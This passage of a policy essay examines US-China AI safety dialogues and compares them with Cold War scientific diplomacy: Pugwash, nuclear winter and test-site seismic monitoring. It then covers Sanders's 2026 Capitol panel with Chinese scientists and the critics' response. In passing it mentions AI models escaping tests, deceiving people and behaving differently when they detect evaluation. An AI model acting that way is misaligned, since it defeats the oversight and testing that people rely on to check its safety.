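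AI was on the agenda again for the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for 24 September 2026. By November the two governments had agreed on their incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods to follow. Both measures are closer to what the scientists asked for than anything the governments had agreed to before. But the governments have taken up only the part of the emergency system proposed in Venice that would not slow AI development.

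An incident channel still requires Chinese officials to tell a rival about failures in an industry they are promoting, such as another Chinese model escaping from a test. Drexel and Kelley's account of SARS and COVID-19 gives reason to doubt that they would do so promptly. American officials would also be tempted to keep quiet about failures at their own companies. A prompt Chinese report of a Chinese accident would be better evidence of official concern than any of the texts in the table.

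## What happened when Soviet scientists warned about nuclear weapons

In their Beijing statement, the IDAIS scientists credited Cold War coordination between scientists and governments with helping to avert a nuclear catastrophe. Supporters of the dialogues often point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the rival blocs began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. After the Venice meeting, Gardels compared the dialogues to Pugwash, which he credited with influencing treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, missile defence, and chemical and biological weapons.

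Critics of the dialogues point to Henry Wallace, a former American vice president who opposed confronting the Soviet Union and ran for president in 1948. After Bernie Sanders hosted Zeng Yi and Xue Lan in the Capitol, the Wall Street Journal columnist Jack Butler wrote that Sanders was repeating the mistake of Wallace, whom the Soviets had "successfully fooled". Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reprints the column. Memoirs, declassified documents and research in Soviet archives now make it possible to test both comparisons.

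### Pugwash and missile defence

The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. *Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) recounts that 22 scientists gathered two years later at a businessman's seaside home in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came as individuals, but the Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend and sent "interpreters" who monitored their remarks and sometimes changed them.

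Other governments also tried to steer their scientists. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the Chinese government kept political control of its delegation, and the US State Department stopped some American advisers from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists. The harshest American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism.

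The best-documented case of Pugwash influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles. American scientists had come to think these defences were dangerous for two reasons. First, if a defence could shoot down 200 warheads, the enemy could restore its threat by building 200 more, probably for less than the defence had cost, so defences would speed up the arms race. Second, a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit by a surprise attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

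The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and two colleagues took this argument to the Soviet delegation in January 1964. Gell-Mann recalled in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that most of the Soviet scientists seemed afraid to speak. Their leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and in good standing with the Party. He told the Americans over breakfast that their paper was "completely crazy", and joked that a Soviet government that accepted it "would not receive a single vote at the next election".

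Later that year, after informal meetings with Americans, Millionshchikov had become more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after noticed the change. His initial hostility makes his later view more credible, because a delegate whose task was to please Americans would have been unlikely to begin by calling their paper crazy. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, found strong evidence that Pugwash changed Soviet scientists' minds. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government.

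The Soviet government may not have needed its scientists to persuade it, because American officials were making the same case against large missile defences. On 16 January 1964, the head of the US arms control agency suggested to the Soviet ambassador over lunch that both countries could give them up. He put the cost of such a system at $15 billion to $20 billion or more, according to the ambassador's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021).

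Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, describes how these approaches reached the Soviet leadership. He was then a Soviet diplomat. His superior, who thought an effective nationwide defence was virtually impossible, had him compile a file of reports on the approaches. Those made to Pugwash scientists were only part of it. Around the start of 1966, the Foreign Ministry used the file to ask the Politburo for a review. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet defence system, repeatedly summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin and asked how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966, Moscow nevertheless told its ambassador to sound out the Americans about limiting defensive and offensive weapons together.

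In public, Soviet leaders continued to oppose limits on defences. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) records that even in talks with President Johnson in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin said he was "still shocked" by the American argument that offensive weapons cost less than defensive ones. Anyone who judged Soviet intentions by that remark would have missed a private inquiry that had begun 15 months earlier.

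In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites. Rani found only weak evidence that the scientists had swayed Soviet leaders, and thought two explanations about equally likely. The leaders may still have hoped that missile defence would work, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably crucial. Or they may already have given up on the technology and conceded little in return for a treaty they wanted anyway.

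Millionshchikov credited Pugwash with contributing to six agreements, but he did so in a 1972 report meant to justify continued state support for the Soviet group. Spencer knew of no independent proof for most of these claims, although she thought the evidence on missile defence was abundant.

### Nuclear winter

The dispute over nuclear winter fits the critics' account better. In 1983, five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across much of the Northern Hemisphere. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war produced 225 million tons of smoke and about three months of freezing temperatures. Evgeny Velikhov, another vice president of the Soviet Academy, assigned the question to a team led by the mathematician Vladimir Aleksandrov. Within months, Aleksandrov presented results that seemed to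 confirm the American ones.

The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) concluded that Moscow was exploiting the theory in a well-coordinated campaign to convince foreign scientists, and through them Western voters, that the American arsenal was too large. Analysts from several American agencies prepared the secret assessment, partly from interviews with a Soviet scientist who had defected. They found that the Soviet research relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. Soviet scientists privately admitted to large uncertainties and to errors that made their results too severe, but in public they followed the Party line that the effects were certain.

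This is serious evidence of dishonesty, and it is more credible because the analysts were not writing for the public. But scientists who overstate their certainty may still believe the danger is real, and American government researchers took it seriously too. According to the National Security Archive, a 1983 study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory said a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature". The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, which sponsored Goure's *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985), expected "atmospheric trauma". Moscow's use of the warning was therefore a poor guide to whether it was true.

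In its assessment, the CIA predicted that the theory alone would not change Soviet nuclear policy, but acknowledged that it did not know the leaders' private views. Velikhov said he had briefed the foreign and defence ministers. The American physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, had testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war. That suggests the warning reached the Soviet leadership, but it does not connect the theory to any particular decision.

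The American analysts also suggested how outsiders might tell whether Soviet leaders believed the theory. A nuclear winter would destroy harvests, so a substantial increase in civil defence food stocks might be an early sign that they did. Storing a year's food is expensive, and a government interested only in foreign opinion would have little reason to do it.

### Monitors at the test site

Velikhov, whom the CIA had called the key promoter of Soviet nuclear winter research, also arranged the clearest case of Soviet scientists giving outsiders something they could check. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration refused to stop American tests, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, according to the news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could weaken a test's seismic signal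 300-fold by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern.

In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe a Moscow workshop in May 1986. There, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov spent the weekend seeking government approval and then signed. The agreement provided for three stations in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the agreement was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

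American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. The same day, in a decision titled *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Soviet leadership told the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the government supported the scientists' agreement. The project suited Moscow because it undercut Washington's reason for continuing to test. One American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected the Soviets' motives were not just scientific, but he thought the experiments were valuable anyway.

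He didn't need to trust the Soviets, because the instruments would record an explosion regardless of anyone's motives. Explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently, and small explosions stand out better at higher frequencies. In 1979, a Norwegian station had used those frequencies to identify a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The American team chose seismometers that could record them, buried the instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise, and used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations.

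American policy changed slowly. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to halt tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but a halt did not become law until October 1992. In 1996, negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It has never entered into force, although von Hippel and colleagues judge that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

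The three physicists took part in these events and have reason to value their own work. Many observers think such activists had a negligible influence on the end of the Cold War, according to the publisher of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a book that argues against that view. Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before Cochran made his proposal, so the stations did not cause Soviet restraint, but they helped convince Americans that they could check it.

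### Henry Wallace and Soviet cheating

Butler also wrote that the Soviets "frequently flouted agreements" and that only American force made them comply. One case supports his charge of cheating. The Soviets built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the missile defence treaty required early-warning radars to stand on a country's edge and face outward. In 1987, Velikhov took an American delegation, including three members of Congress, to see it. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar and unsuited to directing a missile defence, but its location broke the treaty. Two years later, the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and his government began tearing the radar down.

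Washington was right about the radar but wrong when it accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of underground tests. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) write in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* that the discovery of this error helped restart stalled negotiations. Neither always trusting Moscow nor always distrusting it would have led to the right conclusion in both cases.

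Wallace hoped that under friendly competition the Russian and American worlds would "gradually become more alike", a forecast nobody could check at the time. His example is a good reason not to treat Chinese signatures as proof that Beijing will hold back, but it is a weak argument against the IDAIS scientists' proposals, because those included audits and research on verification.

### Where the analogy fails

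Nuclear warheads emit neutrons whether or not an inspector is present. In 1989, a Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up the warheads aboard a Soviet cruiser from 70 metres away. A large AI data centre is hard to hide and uses a great deal of electricity, but its size and power use don't reveal what a model can do or how much of the work on its successor the model is doing. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

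Even counting warheads had limits. Von Hippel's group proposed a way to verify that each country was dismantling its warheads. The US Department of Energy did not dispute the method, but it questioned the value of checking the warheads the Soviets presented when nobody knew how many they had in total. AI inspectors would face the same problem with models that a company keeps for its own use.

Chinese AI is easier to check than Soviet nuclear weapons were in one respect, because foreigners can test China's many open-weight models without Beijing's permission, as American testers did with DeepSeek's, though only after release. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 has no independent means of detecting incidents comparable to the seismometers that detect nuclear tests.

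Soviet scientists also had direct access to the state that owned the weapons. Velikhov was a close adviser to Gorbachev, and for the 1989 experiment he obtained the Black Sea Fleet's flagship for a day. Companies build most of the leading AI models, and no Chinese professor has shown that he could open one of their training runs to foreign inspectors. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) left open whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access to leaders as their Soviet counterparts. He also noted that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are much more common than Soviet-American ones were, so meetings are less special.

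The economic incentives are different too. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, and missile defence was an expensive technology that may never have worked. China's economy is growing relative to America's, and its government expects AI to add to that growth. Beijing would therefore give up much more by slowing AI development than Moscow gave up in the missile defence treaty.

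Cold War scientists also had more time. Eight years passed between Millionshchikov's breakfast with the Americans and the missile defence treaty, and ten between the Moscow workshop and the test ban treaty. The London signatories' forecast about cyberattacks covered only the next year.

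## Whether the warnings persuade Western audiences

Even a sincere warning from a Chinese scientist can change American policy only if Americans take it seriously. Because it comes from China, they may find it surprising and therefore more credible, or they may suspect a trick. The most public test so far came on 29 April 2026, when two Chinese experts spoke at an event Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol.

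### The Capitol panel

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres a month earlier. His panel included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined by video from China. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, the audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, many of whom probably needed little persuading.

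Sanders began by quoting well-known people who had warned about AI. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that he quoted Bengio and Hinton, and right after them Andrew Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He then asked the panel whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and whether Yao was when he spoke of "existential risks".

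Sanders introduced Yao as a Turing Award winner but did not mention that he works in China. Viewers who didn't recognise the name heard one more eminent expert agreeing with the others. Yao's warning is surprising only to people who know he works in China, so the omission removed most of its value as evidence against the view that China doesn't take AI risk seriously.

Zeng agreed with the warnings. He referred to a statement on stopping superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported, apparently the October 2025 call for a prohibition. He said scientists had no evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. He also warned that people overestimate how much today's AI understands, a mistake he thought could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. Sanders summed up Zeng's answer as a fear that AI "could escape us with calamitous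 impacts" and asked whether that was correct. Zeng said it was, although it left out half of what he had said.

Zeng was also more hopeful than Krueger, who put the risk above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng thought a superintelligence might be "super altruistic", and that people could encourage this by treating other animals better. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one, which led him to call AI "a mirror". He told Sanders, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI."

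Zeng's most technical argument was that completely safe AI may be mathematically impossible. He based it on work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved that no single method can settle every mathematical question or predict what every program will do. But their results do not rule out a mathematical proof that a particular system is safe, and the Beijing red lines, which Zeng signed, let developers offer such proofs.

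Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists thought the warnings were not overstated. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's own Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, goes further and counts him among four experts who warned that current assessments may underestimate the risks. The transcript does not support either account of Xue. Sanders asked him whether countries had come together effectively against the threat, but never whether AI might wipe out humanity. Xue replied that countries' efforts were "fragmented", which he blamed on uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than rules do, and geopolitics.

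### What Xue told Americans about China

Xue said that the Chinese government acts quickly even when its rules still have gaps, works with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse", and avoids heavy punishment unless the public interest is clearly in danger. China started with general principles from the expert committee on which he and Zeng both serve, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and later wrote rules for particular technologies. He conceded that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". Zeng added that ten ministries had recently issued rules on humanlike chatbots, partly to keep children from forming very close relationships with them.

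China's AI rules would have been news to an American who thought it had none. But someone looking for evidence of restraint would have found little in them, since a government that avoids heavy punishment and works closely with companies doesn't seem ready to stop one of them from training its best model.

Xue also mentioned rules to make online information "accurate and be true", but nobody asked him who decides what is true. One reader of Pekingnology's transcript complained that the panel had ignored the risk that political elites could use AI to make their rule permanent, and had wanted to hear the Chinese view.

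Xue's boldest claim was that it is "inaccurate" to describe the United States and China as in an AI race. He argued that an unexpected innovation could displace today's leaders, so the real contest is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. He acknowledged the two countries' rivalry and proposed "safe zones" within it, where their scientists could jointly develop safety standards and technical protocols. The proposal is sensible, but the claim about the race probably made sceptics doubt the rest of what he said, because China has a national goal of leading the world in AI.

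Krueger and Tegmark gave better answers to the objection about China. Krueger said "what about China" was one of the two most common replies he heard when he argued for slowing down. He didn't believe the US government had ever told China that AI could kill everyone and that the two countries needed to stop it. Tegmark argued that neither government wants a machine to overthrow it, so each has its own reason not to build superintelligence, just as neither superpower wanted nuclear war. Americans can accept this argument without trusting Zeng or Xue, but they have to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first would lose control of it, and that leaders in Beijing believe this too.

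### What the critics attacked

Several of the attacks came before the panel met. Fox News highlighted the speakers' links to the Chinese state, calling Tsinghua "CCP-funded" and noting that the science ministry backs the committee Xue chairs. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, objected that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" when Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus.

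The conservative Daily Wire took the same approach. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* linked Tsinghua to Chinese cyber-espionage, including a 2018 operation against organisations in Alaska. It also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, who said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. The espionage is a good reason to be cautious about sharing research with Tsinghua, but it has no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI. Zeng also spoke as the head of a different institute. Stoll reported that Zeng blames AI for driving mass surveillance and discrimination, which is an unlikely message for a Party agent to bring to Washington.

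Two weeks later, Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, called Xue and Zeng "top Chinese AI officials" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026). Both are academics who advise the government. Sheehan took such advisory posts as a sign that Chinese scientists' views matter, whereas the critics took them as a reason to ignore the two men. A Chinese scientist with no official connections would be harder to attack, but that scientist's fears would also be much weaker evidence about the Chinese government.

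In a post before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Neither Chinese speaker told Congress what laws to pass, although Zeng supported stopping superintelligence, which would affect American companies more than most. Bessent and Xue did disagree about standards. Xue wanted the two countries to develop them together, whereas Bessent wanted America to set them. But Bessent has since led American talks with China on AI, so he did not object to discussing the subject with Chinese people.

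Others argued that cooperation could not work. The Washington Post published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which noted, in a line Pekingnology quotes, that the "two Chinese academics" had argued for involving the United Nations. In the column that Power Line reprinted, Jack Butler of the Wall Street Journal asked whether America should collaborate with China on AI and answered "No." He cited Beijing's use of technology to repress minorities, its ambition to displace the United States, and his belief that Chinese experiments probably released the virus behind the pandemic. His argument is about whether Beijing would keep a promise, which Xue and Zeng had not addressed. They asked for shared standards but did not discuss how either country would check on the other, although the IDAIS statements they had signed did.

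Sanders defended the invitation by pointing out that Trump was about to visit Beijing. If Trump could sit down with Xi, he told reporters, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China" (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that merely meeting Chinese experts is disloyal, but not to Butler, who could reject cooperation no matter who held the talks.

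### Few critics disputed the danger

The critics had much less to say about the technology. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Sanders's concerns about AI were "overstated" but that he respected them. He then objected to working with an adversary. Butler conceded that some of AI's possible futures "may indeed be scary". Grogan mocked "voices declaring the sky is falling" without explaining why they were wrong. David Sacks disagreed most clearly in this coverage. Stoll quoted him as saying that the biggest risk of AI was George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. But Sacks had often said this before, and he was not responding to Zeng or Xue.

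The critics' silence about the warning is weak evidence that they had no answer to it, or that it persuaded anyone. Those who wrote before the panel had not heard the warning and could react only to the guest list. Those who wrote afterwards may have thought the danger too far-fetched to discuss, or less important than China.

The reaction to the panel is also hard to interpret because Sanders himself is divisive. He is a democratic socialist, and even a Democratic senator, Mark Warner, had called his data centre moratorium "idiocy". The Washington Post called one of his ideas his "worst idea yet" in a different editorial, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Many of the same people would have attacked an all-American panel, though on different grounds.

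Xue and Zeng both signed the Beijing red lines statement of March 2024, which seems to have caused no comparable row in Washington. The fullest accounts of it came from groups already involved in AI safety, such as FAR.AI and Concordia AI. Yet its proposals, including audits and trade penalties, were far more demanding than anything Xue said to Sanders. If American critics were reacting mainly to what Chinese scientists propose, the 2024 statement should have angered them more. The difference in 2026 was that a famous senator with a bill to promote brought the scientists into the Capitol two weeks before a summit with China.

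### Reactive devaluation

In 1988, Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger used the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors told pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. The plan was always the same, but the researchers varied who had supposedly proposed it.

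| Supposed author of the plan | People who thought it favoured America or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Reagan's name added only 10 percentage points to the analysts' score, whereas Gorbachev's took away 36.

Some of that drop may be reasonable. A pedestrian who can't judge the nuclear balance might infer that Gorbachev would not propose cuts that hurt his own country. But it is a mistake to assume that whatever helps one side must hurt the other, because both benefit from avoiding a nuclear war. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) linked the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and to the way people with opposed views move further apart.

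In two later experiments, Ross and other researchers showed Israelis a peace proposal that their own government had made. Participants who were told that it came from the Palestinians rated it lower. Self-described hawks also thought it was bad for their side when they believed a dovish Israeli government had written it, while doves did not. If American hawks react the same way, they may mark down a proposal for cooperation with China because Sanders presents it, whoever else is on the Capitol panel.

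The other experiment took place during a dispute at Stanford University over its investments in apartheid South Africa. Students rated plans to sell the investments more highly when the plans were hypothetical than after the university had announced one. If the same thing happens in diplomacy, Americans could find a verified AI slowdown less appealing once Beijing offers it.

Discussing proposals together may not protect officials from reactive devaluation. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this and other biases that earlier research had connected with hawkish foreign policy, and found that groups were just as susceptible as individuals.

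All these experiments concern proposals, whereas the Chinese scientists make both proposals and factual claims. A listener may find the claim that AI could escape human control more believable from a Chinese scientist, yet like a proposal for common US-Chinese limits less because a Chinese scientist supports it. The reaction to the panel fits this pattern, since critics attacked cooperation and mostly did not dispute the danger. A joint statement may lose less support than one from Chinese scientists alone, because Americans signed it too, but the experiment with pedestrians did not test a proposal presented as the joint work of Reagan and Gorbachev.

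Distrust by itself should not make a listener less worried about AI. A scientist's signature on a warning should lower a listener's confidence that Chinese scientists fear a catastrophe only if the listener thinks unworried scientists are more likely to sign than worried ones. As an invented example, suppose a listener is 30% confident and thinks a worried scientist has a 60% chance of signing and an unworried one an 80% chance. A signature would then lower the listener's confidence to about 24%. To think unworried scientists are more likely to sign, a listener would have to believe that Beijing stages such warnings and keeps the truly frightened scientists quiet. Most of Sanders's critics suggested only that he was naive to provide a platform.

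### What the polls leave open

General polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% thought AI would do more harm than good and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. At the panel, Tegmark said polling showed that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence.

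Those figures measure what people think before anyone brings up China. An opponent of regulation will bring it up at once, and a person who wants stricter rules may want them less after hearing that China would overtake America. The figures also can't show whether it would help to add that some of China's leading scientists want limits too. A survey experiment could find out, by giving people the Beijing red lines and randomly varying who they are told wrote them:

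- no named author
- American scientists
- Chinese scientists
- American and Chinese scientists together
- the Chinese government.

The researchers would then ask separately whether AI could escape human control, whether China would keep an agreement, whether America should adopt the limits alone, and whether it should adopt them jointly with China, with inspections. A single question about "support" could hide opposite effects, because Chinese authorship might make people more worried about AI but less willing to make a deal. Showing some people Sanders as the presenter and others a Republican would help separate dislike of China from dislike of Sanders.

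Such a study would need nearly 1,600 readers for each version, or almost 8,000 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions when opinion is about evenly split. A few dozen people would be enough to detect an effect as large as the gap between Reagan and Gorbachev.

### Specialists and partisans

Specialists in Chinese AI policy have more reason to change their minds than people who see a clip from the Capitol. In May 2026, specialists writing for the Carnegie Endowment judged that the recognition of extreme AI risks was "no longer one-sided". They cited technical work rather than a signed statement. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered its results similar to his own company's. The specialists thought this made possible a narrow conversation between the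 American and Chinese governments on extreme risks that could not have happened before, though they still rejected a grand bargain on AI.

Other specialists may have changed their minds without saying so. Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. Opinions varied widely, but about a quarter of those surveyed had noticed professional pressure to sound more hawkish. Many feared seeming naive or compromised because of their views on China or ties to it. Some avoided words such as "engagement", according to The Wire China. Cerny told the magazine that "the most common outcome is that people change their rhetoric", so experts can seem more confrontational than they are. A specialist who found Yao's warning convincing would therefore have a reason to cite Hinton instead.

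Worry about AI has spread among conservatives without help from Chinese scientists. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced bills to restrict some of its uses. Yet Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger. These Republicans already believe that AI is dangerous. Zeng can't give them the reason they would need to believe that Beijing would keep to a deal.

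Some safety campaigners have adjusted their message accordingly. The Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to reach conservatives, does not present the Chinese as sharing its concerns. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that America must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). His approach leaves room for negotiations but gives listeners no reason to expect them to succeed.

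The panel pleased people who already agreed with Sanders. An opinion article in Common Dreams praised him for bringing the danger of superintelligence into progressive politics. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* on 11 May, he cited the American and Chinese scientists' warning and asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines". Later in the year he announced a bill to ban superintelligence and have the government work with other countries to prevent it worldwide. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cosponsored it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

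Critics who rejected Bernie Sanders's proposals did not always reject safeguards. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* opposed his pause on AI development but said a responsible policy would set guardrails for the largest models, autonomous systems with internet access and AI tools connected to biological laboratories. These overlap with the dangers described in the IDAIS statements. A reader with those views might accept several of the scientists' safety measures if they came from an American source, but refuse to negotiate with China about any of them.

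In September, Sanders called Trump a "great deal maker" and asked him to negotiate a comprehensive AI treaty with Xi, as Reagan had negotiated with Gorbachev over nuclear arms. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported the appeal on 14 September, the day Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy".
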